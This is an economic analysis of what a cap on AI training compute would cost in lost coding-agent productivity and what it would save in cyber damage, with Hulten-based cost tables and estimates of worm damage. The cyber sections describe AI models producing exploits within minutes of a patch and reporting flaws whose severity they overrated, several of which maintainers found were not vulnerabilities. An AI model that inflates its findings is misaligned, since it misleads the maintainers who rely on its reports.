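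Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps brought consumers little benefit. That seems right for most new apps so far, but it is a narrow test of what coding agents are worth. Three months is a short time for an app to gain users. The store data also exclude improvements to existing apps and the software that companies write for their own use, which is where much of the spending on agents goes.

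### What companies notice

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about AI in their organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a fifth of respondents' organisations were scaling up coding agents, including 31% of those with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue. It also reports that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

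This use of AI-written software wouldn't appear in app store data. The company saves the price of the product it didn't buy, minus the cost of building and maintaining its own. The country gains less, because the company that would have sold the product loses the sale.

Eighty percent of respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37%, about the same share as a year earlier, said that it had added to their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes). The 37% figure covers every use of AI, from chatbots to factory planning, so it doesn't show that coding agents fail to raise profits. Among organisations that use AI in software engineering, about a third reported lower costs in that function and a similar share reported higher revenue.

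These answers are opinions, and METR's first trial gives reason to doubt opinions of this kind. Profit can also stay flat while customers benefit. If every company in an industry makes its software more cheaply, competition may lead them all to lower their prices.

### Newer models or wider use

A researcher could learn what a freeze would cost by giving half of a company's programmers a new model and the other half last year's model, with the same version of the coding tool, and counting what each group finished. None of the studies above did this. The benchmarks in the system cards compare models on the same tasks, but they don't include the colleagues, reviewers and customers who limit the gain in practice.

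In METR's first trial, in early 2025, tasks took developers 19% longer with AI than without it. In the second, later that year, the ten developers who returned took 18% less time with AI. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would therefore have gone from 119 minutes with AI to 82, a reduction of 31%. This comparison is only approximate, because the developers had also gained experience, switched tools, and stopped submitting some kinds of tasks. The 119 minutes is also an average for all sixteen original developers, not just the ten who returned.

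Demirer and colleagues have better evidence on newer models. They followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, tracking their output as Anthropic updated the model behind it. The developers' gain in commits fell from its early peak and levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. The gain showed no later rise among people who had adopted Copilot's autocomplete in mid-2022, when the model behind it stayed the same for months. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the effect grew mainly because the models improved, not because developers had more practice.

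The timing is persuasive, but the series ends in December 2025, only weeks after Opus 4.5 was released. Anthropic was also improving Claude Code during this period, and developers who adopt a tool in its first three weeks are hardly typical. The comparison with autocomplete is less useful than it could be, because handing work to an agent takes more skill and practice than accepting or rejecting a suggested line.

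He and his colleagues tried to separate the two causes but could not. When they added the release dates of the three models to their analysis, each release appeared to raise output. But so did a made-up release date in August 2025, when none of the three came out. The company's use of AI was rising so steeply that any date would have looked like a turning point. Their records also don't show which model a developer used.

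Even so, their results suggest that practice doesn't explain all of the increase. In their month-by-month analysis, output reached 1.55 times its earlier level six months after a developer adopted AI and 1.99 times after nine months. In the version of their statistical model without month effects, the coefficient on past AI-written code is 0.041. With a coefficient that small, a developer's total of AI-written lines would have had to grow more than 400-fold in those three months for accumulated use alone to explain the rise, so something else must have contributed. For a developer who started in July 2025, those months ran from January to April 2026. Opus 4.6 came out during that period, but the company also expanded automatic review and introduced its own agents at around that time, so the rest of the rise can't all be attributed to the newer model.

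Better models may also lead programmers to use agents more. Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, whose 2026 study Demirer and colleagues cite, found that Cursor users sent agents 44% more messages per week after Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appeared, with the increase concentrated in harder tasks. If programmers hand over more work because the model is better, an analysis that holds the amount of use constant will attribute the resulting output to use rather than to the model. A freeze would also prevent that additional use.

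Claude Code users made 2.4 times as many commits in weeks 11 to 20 after adopting it as they had before, and 3.0 times as many in weeks 21 to 30, an increase of 25% between the two periods. About 23% of the gain in their commits, measured on a logarithmic scale, carried through to releases. If newer models caused all of that 25% increase, they would have raised releases by roughly 5% in ten weeks.

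The estimated loss of around 5% of releases from missing one round of models would be too high if practice or better tools caused part of the increase. It would be too low if newer models help with review and testing, because more of the gain would reach users. The estimated 29% gain in releases is also imprecise, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. Still, 5% is a more realistic starting point than the 180% rise in commits, because commits don't measure how much software is released.

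Companies would keep adopting today's agents under a freeze, and adoption is far from complete. The company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months to double its output, despite unlimited budgets and pressure from senior management. Most organisations in McKinsey's survey had not yet begun to use coding agents on a large scale. But companies could not hand over the jobs that today's models get wrong. If those jobs include reviewing and testing code, a freeze would preserve the bottleneck that now keeps the gains small.

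## What the loss would be for the whole economy

Programmers' pay is only about 1% of American national output, so even a large improvement in their work adds little to the total. If the country missed a round of AI models that would have given it 5% more software for the same pay, it would lose about 0.05% of its output. Economists have a theorem for this conversion and can use it to estimate roughly what a cap would cost.

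### From a productivity gain to national output

Suppose programming costs a country $100 billion a year, and a new tool lets companies get the same software for $90 billion. The country now has $10 billion worth of labour free for other work. If those people are as productive in their new jobs as they were in the old ones, national output rises by about $10 billion. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, states the general rule:

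proportional gain in output ≈ activity's share of the economy × its productivity gain.

The formal version, as *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives it, is

∂ log(GDP) / ∂ log(τ) = (spending on what the technology produces) / GDP,

where τ is the technology's productivity. The paper's example is a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending. If it becomes 10% less productive, output falls by about a fiftieth.

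For programming, a 1.5% share and a 20% productivity gain give 0.015 × 0.20 = 0.003, or 0.3% of output. The 20% figure is reasonable for a first illustration because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that most experiments in real workplaces find productivity gains of 15% to 30% from AI, though these experiments cover many kinds of work besides programming.

The theorem is exact only for small changes. It also describes the long run, after workers and money have moved to their best uses, and it assumes that prices reflect what things are worth.

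### How much programming the economy pays for

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), American employers had 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025, earning an average of $148,100. Adding other programmers, testers, and web developers and designers brings the total to 2,150,380, with average pay of $139,850. These figures leave out the self-employed and benefits such as health insurance. The table includes an assumed 40% on top of pay for benefits and payroll taxes.

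Data USA, a website that republishes public statistics, counts more developers and reports higher pay. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), a study of AI-written code on GitHub by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, estimates how much programming people do in nearly 900 American occupations. An earlier version values a 2.4% increase in programming at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year, which implies a third figure for the value of all programming, $400 billion to $600 billion a year.

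The last column divides each total by American output, which was roughly $31 trillion in 2025.

| Who is counted | People | Average pay | Total | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250 billion | 0.8% |
| All software and web jobs, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,150,380 | $139,850 | $301 billion | 1.0% |
| The same jobs with benefits | 2,150,380 | $195,790 | $421 billion | 1.4% |
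| Software developers, Data USA | 2,019,249 | $154,076 | $311 billion | 1.0% |
| Programming in all occupations, implied by Daniotti and colleagues | not given | not given | $400–600 billion | 1.3–1.9% |

Based on official pay figures alone, the 20% gain is worth $60 billion a year, or 0.2% of output. With benefits included, it is worth $84 billion, close to the 0.3% in the first illustration. But both figures are the difference between having AI and having none, so they apply to a rollback rather than a freeze.

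### The yearly cost of a cap

The yearly cost of a cap is

share × (gain without the cap − gain with the cap) × output.

The yearly cost of the cap is the cost of programming times the difference between the two gains. Output cancels because the share is the cost of programming divided by output, so an error in the $31 trillion output figure would change the percentages but not the dollar amounts. The gain from companies adopting today's agents also cancels if it would be the same with or without the cap.

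Three inputs remain. The first is W, the yearly cost of programming. The second is g, the gain that better models would add each year without a cap, in percentage points of programming output and after the cost of running them. The third is the part of that gain that a cap removes. By the delay formula, with training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency growing by a factor of a, the cap removes ln(5) / ln(5a) of each year's progress. If the gap between the two worlds widens steadily, the total loss over T years is

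W × g × (part removed) × T² / 2.

The middle case bases g on the estimate that one round of new models, around the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out, raised software releases by roughly 5%. It assumes one such round a year, and the high case assumes three. The low case assumes that most of the 5% rise came from practice and better tools, so new models add only 2 percentage points a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
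|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of programming (W) | $300 billion | $420 billion | $600 billion |
| Gain from new models each year (g) | 2 points | 5 points | 15 points |
| Yearly growth in efficiency (a) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Part of the gain removed | 47% | 59% | 70% |
| Loss over one year | $1.4 billion | $6.2 billion | $32 billion |
| Loss over three years | $13 billion | $56 billion | $284 billion |
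| Loss over five years | $35 billion | $155 billion | $788 billion |
| Yearly loss by the end of year five | $14 billion | $62 billion | $315 billion |
| The same as a share of output | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The calculation covers only the United States, holds the cost of programming constant and does not discount later years.

Of the three inputs, *g* affects the loss most. Changing it alone moves the middle case's five-year loss from $155 billion to as little as $62 billion or as much as $465 billion. Changing *W* alone gives a range of $111 billion to $221 billion, and changing *a* alone gives $123 billion to $184 billion. Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency grows, but learning what a better model adds to finished software would be more useful for estimating the cost of a cap.

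The length of the cap matters more than any of these factors. A five-year cap costs 25 times as much as a one-year cap, because the gap keeps widening and each year's loss adds to the total. A government could reduce the cost more by setting an early end date than by loosening the cap slightly.

These cases assume a ceiling at the level of today's largest training runs. Scher and colleagues propose a lower limit of 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, new models trained under that limit would take more than six years to match today's models. The limit would therefore remove the whole gain for five years, except for any gain from further training of old models, and the loss in the middle case would be about $263 billion.

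Judging by sales figures, the middle case may be too low. One year of new models added an estimated $12 billion to $30 billion to yearly spending on coding tools, or 3% to 7% of the $420 billion. Companies that pay this much presumably expect to gain more than they spend, yet in the middle case their net gain is 5%, or $21 billion. Their actual gain may be larger, because release counts miss most software that companies write for their own use. But some buyers may have overspent, which would explain why others began to ration their programmers' use of the tools.

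Nobody could check these amounts against national statistics while a cap was in force. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4% (*GDP Price Index*, 2026), then raised it to 4.3% a month later (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). That 0.9-point revision changes the level of output by about 0.2%, as much as the middle case's yearly loss after five years of a cap.

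### How this compares with published estimates

Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI-written code was worth $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year in the United States at the end of 2024, compared with having none. They call the estimate conservative and say that the larger effects found in experiments would raise it well beyond that range. Applying their later figure of a 3.6% rise in output to the same programming costs would give $14 billion to $22 billion. Both ranges describe what coding tools contributed before most programmers had agents, so they are a poor guide to what a cap would remove in 2027.

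Forecasts for AI as a whole cover far more work than programming, yet some are surprisingly small. The best-known cautious one comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, who uses a version of Hulten's theorem. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, writes the formula as four numbers multiplied together: the share of tasks AI can do, the fraction of those where using it pays, labour's share of costs and the gain per task. Acemoglu's inputs are roughly

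19.9% × 23% × 57% × 27% = 0.7%.

This is the rise in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and equipment, over ten years.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates about 20% over the same period. It keeps two of Acemoglu's inputs but replaces the 27% gain per task with a projected 175.1%, based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers who used models of different strength. It also leaves out the 23%, so it assumes that using AI will be profitable on every task AI can do. The first change multiplies the result by 6.5 and the second by 4.3, which together account for the 28-fold difference.

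The higher estimate uses a productivity gain of 175.1% where Acemoglu's formula requires the saving in cost, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone who becomes 175.1% more productive needs 36% of the original time, a saving of 64%. With that number, the formula gives about 7%.

| Estimate | What it includes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | AI-written code in the US in 2024, compared with none | $9.6–14.4 billion a year |
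| Middle case without a cap | Better coding models only, US | $21 billion more each year |
| Acemoglu | Generative AI in all work, over ten years | 0.7%, or about $22 billion more each year |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | AI in all work, with models still improving, over ten years | 20%, or about $620 billion more each year |

The last two rows spread the ten-year gain evenly over American output of $31 trillion.

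In the middle case, better coding models alone add almost as much each year as Acemoglu expects from AI in all kinds of work. Both estimates can be right only if AI adds almost nothing outside programming. Acemoglu made his estimate before there were capable coding agents, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that it rests partly on the view that AI will have more trouble with complex work that depends on context. Agents now do a good deal of that work in programming, so his estimate is probably too low for software. It could still be about right for other jobs, because few of them have tests like those that show a coding agent whether it has succeeded.

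If the higher estimate's 175.1% gain built up evenly from zero over ten years, people would become about 11% more productive each year as models improved. That falls between the middle and high values of g. It suggests that a g of 15 points is not absurd, although the projection is for consulting rather than programming and assumes that a past trend will continue for a decade.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but omits the most important part, research and development. The essay suggests that productivity growth could double if more fields made their advances with large amounts of computing. In an economy whose productivity grows 1% a year, each year of doubled growth would add about $310 billion to yearly output, 25 times what a year of the cap removes in the middle case. But the essay covers computing in all of science, and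 a cap on general-purpose models would affect only some of that, since many scientific models are small enough to stay under the ceiling.

### Investment

The formula also leaves out what companies build in order to use AI. *AI and the Economy* (2026) separates two ways in which AI can raise output. A country can accumulate AI as an additional kind of equipment, or it can produce more from the labour and equipment it already has. Hulten's theorem measures only the second. But companies usually invest more when work becomes more productive, which raises output by more than the theorem predicts.

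If a cap led companies to cancel data centres, growth would fall at once, well before programmers missed any new models. The Conference Board, a business research group quoted by Advisor Perspectives, expects AI-related investment to play a larger part in sustaining American growth as consumer spending weakens. The loss from cancelled centres would be mostly temporary, because some of the builders and electricians would find other work within months. Its size would depend on how many of the planned centres are for training models rather than serving customers.

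### Software that nobody would have written

An estimate based on Hulten's theorem includes the value of time saved on work that people already do, but it captures little of the value of work that becomes worthwhile only when it is cheap.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a custom program costs $10,000 and a region's small businesses order 10 a year. An agent cuts the price to $2,000, and they now order 50. They save $8,000 on each of the original 10, or $80,000. Each of the other 40 is worth between $2,000 and $10,000 to the business that orders it. If those values are spread evenly, the businesses gain an average of $4,000 on each, or $160,000 on the 40. The simple formula counts only the $80,000 saved on the original 10, so it misses the two-thirds of the benefit that comes from programs that would not otherwise exist.

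This gain is consumer surplus. When the buyers are companies, much of it eventually appears in national output as cheaper or better products. National output excludes most of the value of programs that people make for themselves. W also excludes these people's work if it counts only professional programmers, which is one reason to prefer the wider estimate from Daniotti and colleagues.

The evidence on the size of this surplus is mixed. The extra apps in app stores did not increase total downloads, but about a third of organisations in McKinsey's survey chose to build some software instead of buying it, presumably to save money. None of this evidence separates the effects of new models from those of old ones. Under a freeze, people could still make any program that today's agents can manage, so they would lose only the surplus from harder programs.

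Coding agents may also reduce the supply of some software. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) points out that many people who maintain free software benefit from users' attention, for example when users read their documentation and contact them. An agent can pick and install a free package without the programmer visiting the project. If maintainers get less in return, some will stop sharing their work, and every company that uses it will suffer. Better agents could make this worse, so a cap might prevent some of the harm. But programmers already use agents this way, and a freeze would not stop them.

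### Programmers who lose their jobs

When an agent saves people time, national output grows only if those people find something else to do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises work by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which automation takes tasks away from workers, while higher productivity and new kinds of task create demand for workers. Which effect is larger depends on the case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that employment can rise if customers want more of the product, and that firms may cut jobs if customers don't.

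In the middle case, a cap holds programmers' output about 3% below what it would have been by the end of the first year. If, at the extreme, companies wanted no more software, then without the cap they would need about 62,000 fewer of the 2.15 million people in software jobs. If each of those people spent six months out of work, the country would lose about $6 billion of labour, as much as the cap costs in its first year. Over five years, the unemployment would cost about $30 billion and the cap $155 billion. Under these assumptions, avoiding unemployment could offset nearly all the cost of a short cap, but not of a long one.

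The official outlook is less gloomy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects the number of software developers and testers to grow 10% between 2025 and 2035, compared with the 15% it projected a year earlier for 2024 to 2034. Even the slower growth implies that most people who lost a programming job could find another. But the job market could still be bad for a few years within that decade, and the new jobs may not go to the people who lost theirs.

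A programmer who loses a job paying $140,000 a year and finds one paying $90,000 may never recover the difference, even if national output goes up. Spreading the $6 billion loss over the whole country hides how much such workers lose. A cap would postpone their losses, but it would be a clumsy way to help them, since a government could give displaced programmers generous support for much less than a long cap would cost.

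### Coding agents in AI research

AI companies use coding agents to develop better models, so a cap could slow the research that leads to later gains. The size of this effect is hard to judge, as Anthropic's experience shows. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, and code output per person has risen eightfold. Yet Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

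Agents can make coding much faster without speeding up research nearly as much. Suppose writing code took 40% of the time in a research project, and agents made it eight times faster. The project would then take 60% + 5% = 65% of its original time, so research would move about 1.5 times as fast. For the pace to double, coding would have had to take 57% of the original time. Even the 1.5 figure overstates the gain, because the eightfold speedup measures the amount of code, and when programmers elsewhere produced much more code, their output of finished software grew much less. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

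Researchers do seem to use newer models more. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, reproduces an OpenAI chart of what its researchers spend on AI each day. Spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000, about the average pay of an American software developer. But OpenAI doesn't pay retail prices for its own models, and heavy use doesn't prove the research went faster.

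If AI models speed up the discovery of better methods, the loss from a cap grows only if the models it prevents would have been better at research than the ones it allows. In the delay formula with a = 3, a cap makes the logarithm of effective compute fall behind by ln 5 = 1.61 a year. If models made better methods arrive 1.5 times as fast with or without the cap, the gap would still widen by 1.61 a year, because both cases would gain the same extra progress. If only the prevented models sped up methods by that much, and today's models added nothing, the gap would widen by 2.16 a year, and the middle case's five-year loss would rise from $155 billion to about $208 billion. If the prevented models doubled the pace, the loss would be $261 billion.

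Some of that is already in the total, because AI was helping with research while companies were building the models behind the 5-point estimate.

A larger loss would require a feedback loop, in which each better model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did. "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, examines this possibility. In a METR research note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill describe the paper as a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. They want to know whether to expect capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, to grow even faster.

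One reason for doubt is that agents may find only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it clears them quickly, and the rest of the harvest depends on people with ladders. Similarly, an agent's large early gains would be weak evidence of how much it would contribute later. A better model might find harder improvements, however, and a cap would prevent companies from building it.

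Slow steps elsewhere in research could also weaken the loop. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a model by Jones and Tonetti (2026) in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. In the model, growth still speeds up less than one might expect, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another and people's own work improves slowly. In AI research, the slow step might be deciding which experiment to run or waiting for a large one to finish.

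If the feedback loop did occur, the steady gap used in the cost table would be wrong. Suppose new models add 5 points in the first year without a cap, and each later year adds 50% more than the one before, while progress under the cap stays as slow as in the middle case. The five-year loss would then be about $375 billion instead of $155 billion, with about half of it in the fifth year. The first-year loss would still be about $6 billion. A government unsure about feedback loops would risk little economically with a one-year cap, but would need a much better forecast before committing to a five-year cap.

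## What a cap would save in cyber losses, and what defenders would lose

Reducing cyber losses justifies a cap only if the damage prevented is worth more than the software that would go unbuilt. The best-known damage figures count all cybercrime, most of which would happen with or without stronger AI, so they don't measure how much damage a cap would prevent. A cap would also hurt the people who repair software, since they use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

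### What cyberattacks cost now

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects the reports, lists investment scams as the largest item, at $8.6 billion. A scammer can persuade someone to buy worthless cryptocurrency without exploiting a software flaw. Without fraud, the total is about $3.2 billion.

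The true losses are larger, because an unknown number of victims never report the crime, as CyberScoop points out. A break-in can also cost a company far more than the money stolen. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the credit company Equifax. A data breach cost it $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. Some of this was not a loss to the country, since settlements move money between parties and the improvements bought better security.

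Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer most from AI-driven attacks. They often cannot get the best defensive models or afford the staff to use them, and a small company may not survive a serious attack.

A far larger number, $10.5 trillion a year, often appears in speeches and sales material. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company, forecast in 2020 that cybercrime would cost the world that much by 2025. It started from $6 trillion for 2021 and added 15% a year, so the figure is an extrapolation rather than a count. It also combines stolen money with lost productivity, stolen designs and damaged reputations, which are hard to value and partly overlap.

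A rough check suggests the $10.5 trillion figure is much too high. Suppose victims report only a tenth of their losses to the FBI, and other countries lose the same share of their output as the United States. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so worldwide losses would be $21 billion × 10 × 4, or about $840 billion. That is less than a tenth of $10.5 trillion.

Older estimates of cyber losses have a poor record. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the research organisation GovAI note that many came from consultancies that did not publish their methods and may have benefited from high figures. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

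### What a worm can do

Halstead and Righetti study worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The two most damaging recent ones, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017 and made files unusable. Both relied on exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploits in April 2017, and attackers had used them in both worms within about two months.

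For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on an academic study that added $1.8 billion in losses at eight large victims to a $7.3 billion fall in revenue among firms that depended on them. The total is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. This may be too high, because rivals probably won some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out companies in Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

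Their estimate for WannaCry, about $1 billion, is weaker. They scaled up the losses of English hospitals to the whole world, and they have little confidence in the result.

Both worms could have done much more harm. WannaCry stopped encrypting files if a certain nonsense web address existed, and a researcher registered that address about seven hours into the attack. Infections had been doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, and at that rate ten more hours would have brought 78 million infections and $674 billion of damage. Halstead and Righetti consider this estimate too high, partly because companies would have disconnected their machines. A company that has already shut down because a tenth of its computers are infected also loses less from each further infection.

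The insurer Lloyd's modeled three scenarios for a similar worm, with losses from $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms would have cost around $100 billion. For a major worm today, they use a loss range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

### The part that stronger AI would add

A cap can prevent only the damage that stronger models would add. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that crimes involving AI, which the FBI counted separately for the first time, caused nearly $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. A freeze would not save that money, because the models the criminals used would stay in service.

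Halstead and Righetti come closer to measuring the right quantity. They surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about two scenarios. One assumed no further progress in AI. The other assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months, meaning one that takes control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. It also assumed that the AI model had no safeguards and that anyone could download it.

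| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | Elite exploits widely available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, experts | about 12% | 41% | 29 points |
| The same, superforecasters | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Expected damage from all worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | $52 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | $23 billion |

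The damage figures are probably too high. WannaCry and NotPetya were the only worms to cost $1 billion or more between 2009 and 2025, an average of about $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti therefore find the survey's starting points of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. Their model multiplies the chance that various attackers are able and willing to release a worm by the damage it would do. It estimates the added damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, counting only the first major worm.

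These figures cover only worms. They leave out espionage, theft and attacks on single companies, so the full saving from a cap could be larger. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round.

Timing is a bigger problem for a freeze in late 2026. The survey closed in January, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model at that level, without safeguards, would already meet their definition. If so, a freeze at the level of today's best models would come too late to prevent the dangerous skill from emerging. The added damage would then depend on whether other developers built models with the same skill and released them freely. A ceiling far below today's largest training runs could slow those developers but would cost much more.

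Safeguards already prevent some of this harm, so that part should not count as savings from a cap. The typical respondent thought that keeping a model on its developer's computers, with filters, would lower the risk compared with releasing it openly. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected skilled attackers to get around the filters.

### What defenders have found and fixed

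Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations search their own software with Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

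Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 of these projects itself and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the numbers for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
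| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. People have to check each report, write a fix and test it, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, doubts some of these numbers. In November he counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Part of the gap between 217 and 629 may come from delay, because Anthropic publishes a flaw's details only after a waiting period. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which reports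 an earlier count, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Maintainers have to spend time checking weak reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analysed 34 by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject because VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability information, but Stenberg's experience supports him.

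Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, compared with around 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday had reported in October that Microsoft credits AI for the volume.

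Most of these repairs probably prevent no attack. Researchers catalogued roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and only around 200 were added to the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used. Nobody can tell in advance which flaws attackers will use, so defenders still have to fix many harmless ones to remove a few dangerous ones. But valuing every repair as a prevented break-in would greatly exaggerate what defenders would lose under a cap.

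### Why slow patching favours attackers

A patch protects a computer only after somebody installs it. It also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos Preview produced exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first 31 minutes after the patch came out. In November 2026, Google reported that at least one group of attackers no longer needed a human for this step (Help Net Security, *Week in review*, 2026).

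Many organisations take far longer than that to update. Murphy and Stone cite a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Surnow puts the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks at 1.5 days in 2026, down from 2.3 years in 2018.

To see how much these delays matter, suppose owners install a patch at a steady rate, so that 90% of computers have it after 30 days. The table gives the average time a computer spends unpatched while attackers have a working exploit.

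| Time attackers need | 90% patched in 30 days | 90% patched in 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 2.6 days | less than an hour |
| 1.5 days | 11.6 days | 1.9 days |
| None | 13.0 days | 3.0 days |

When the time attackers need falls from three weeks to 1.5 days, exposure rises more than fourfold in the slower case. This is the strongest part of the argument that better AI helps attackers first. Halstead and Righetti accept that argument for the first few months after a new model appears, because AI speeds up writing exploits and patches more than installing the patches.

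But the example suggests that a freeze in late 2026 would come too late to prevent most of the increase. Attackers already need only 1.5 days, so even if they needed no time at all, exposure would rise by at most another 12%. Stronger models could still let more people carry out such attacks, which a freeze would help prevent. Faster installation would do more than a freeze, since it would cut exposure from 11.6 days to 1.9 even if attackers keep the models they have.

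### Flaws that neither side would find

The usual objection to freezing AI is that it would also freeze defence. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) says that many of the other flaws the model found had existed for 10 to 15 years. Under a freeze, flaws too subtle for today's models to find would stay in place.

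A flaw that defenders miss because of the cap is safe from attack only if attackers are under the same limit. The NSA secretly used EternalBlue, the exploit that later powered WannaCry, for at least five years, and it found the flaw without AI. A government that secretly trained a stronger model would have the same advantage over every defender who obeyed the cap.

Whether better models would help defenders more than attackers depends largely on how many flaws get repaired. Imagine an old program with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders have equally good models, and each side has a probability p of finding any given flaw. Defenders repair a share f of what they find. The number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

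100 × p × (1 − f × p).

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 58 |

Better models eventually help defenders only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. If they repair all of them, better models help attackers at first and defenders later, so a freeze around the turning point would stop progress when attackers' advantage is greatest. If they repair only 40%, better models help attackers at every level of capability.

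Mozilla is above that level, since it fixed all 271 flaws. Open-source projects may not be. Even if all 629 patches by November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, maintainers would have repaired 39% of them in more than five months. The real share could be higher, because some of those reports were false alarms and some repairs go unannounced. A freeze would therefore probably make browsers and phones less secure, because their makers repair flaws quickly, but it might protect users of neglected software.

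The formula assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, but in practice they often find the same flaws. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen a researcher independently find a bug that AI had already identified. This overlap helps defenders who repair quickly, because their repairs remove the flaws attackers are most likely to know, but it doesn't help defenders who don't read the bug reports.

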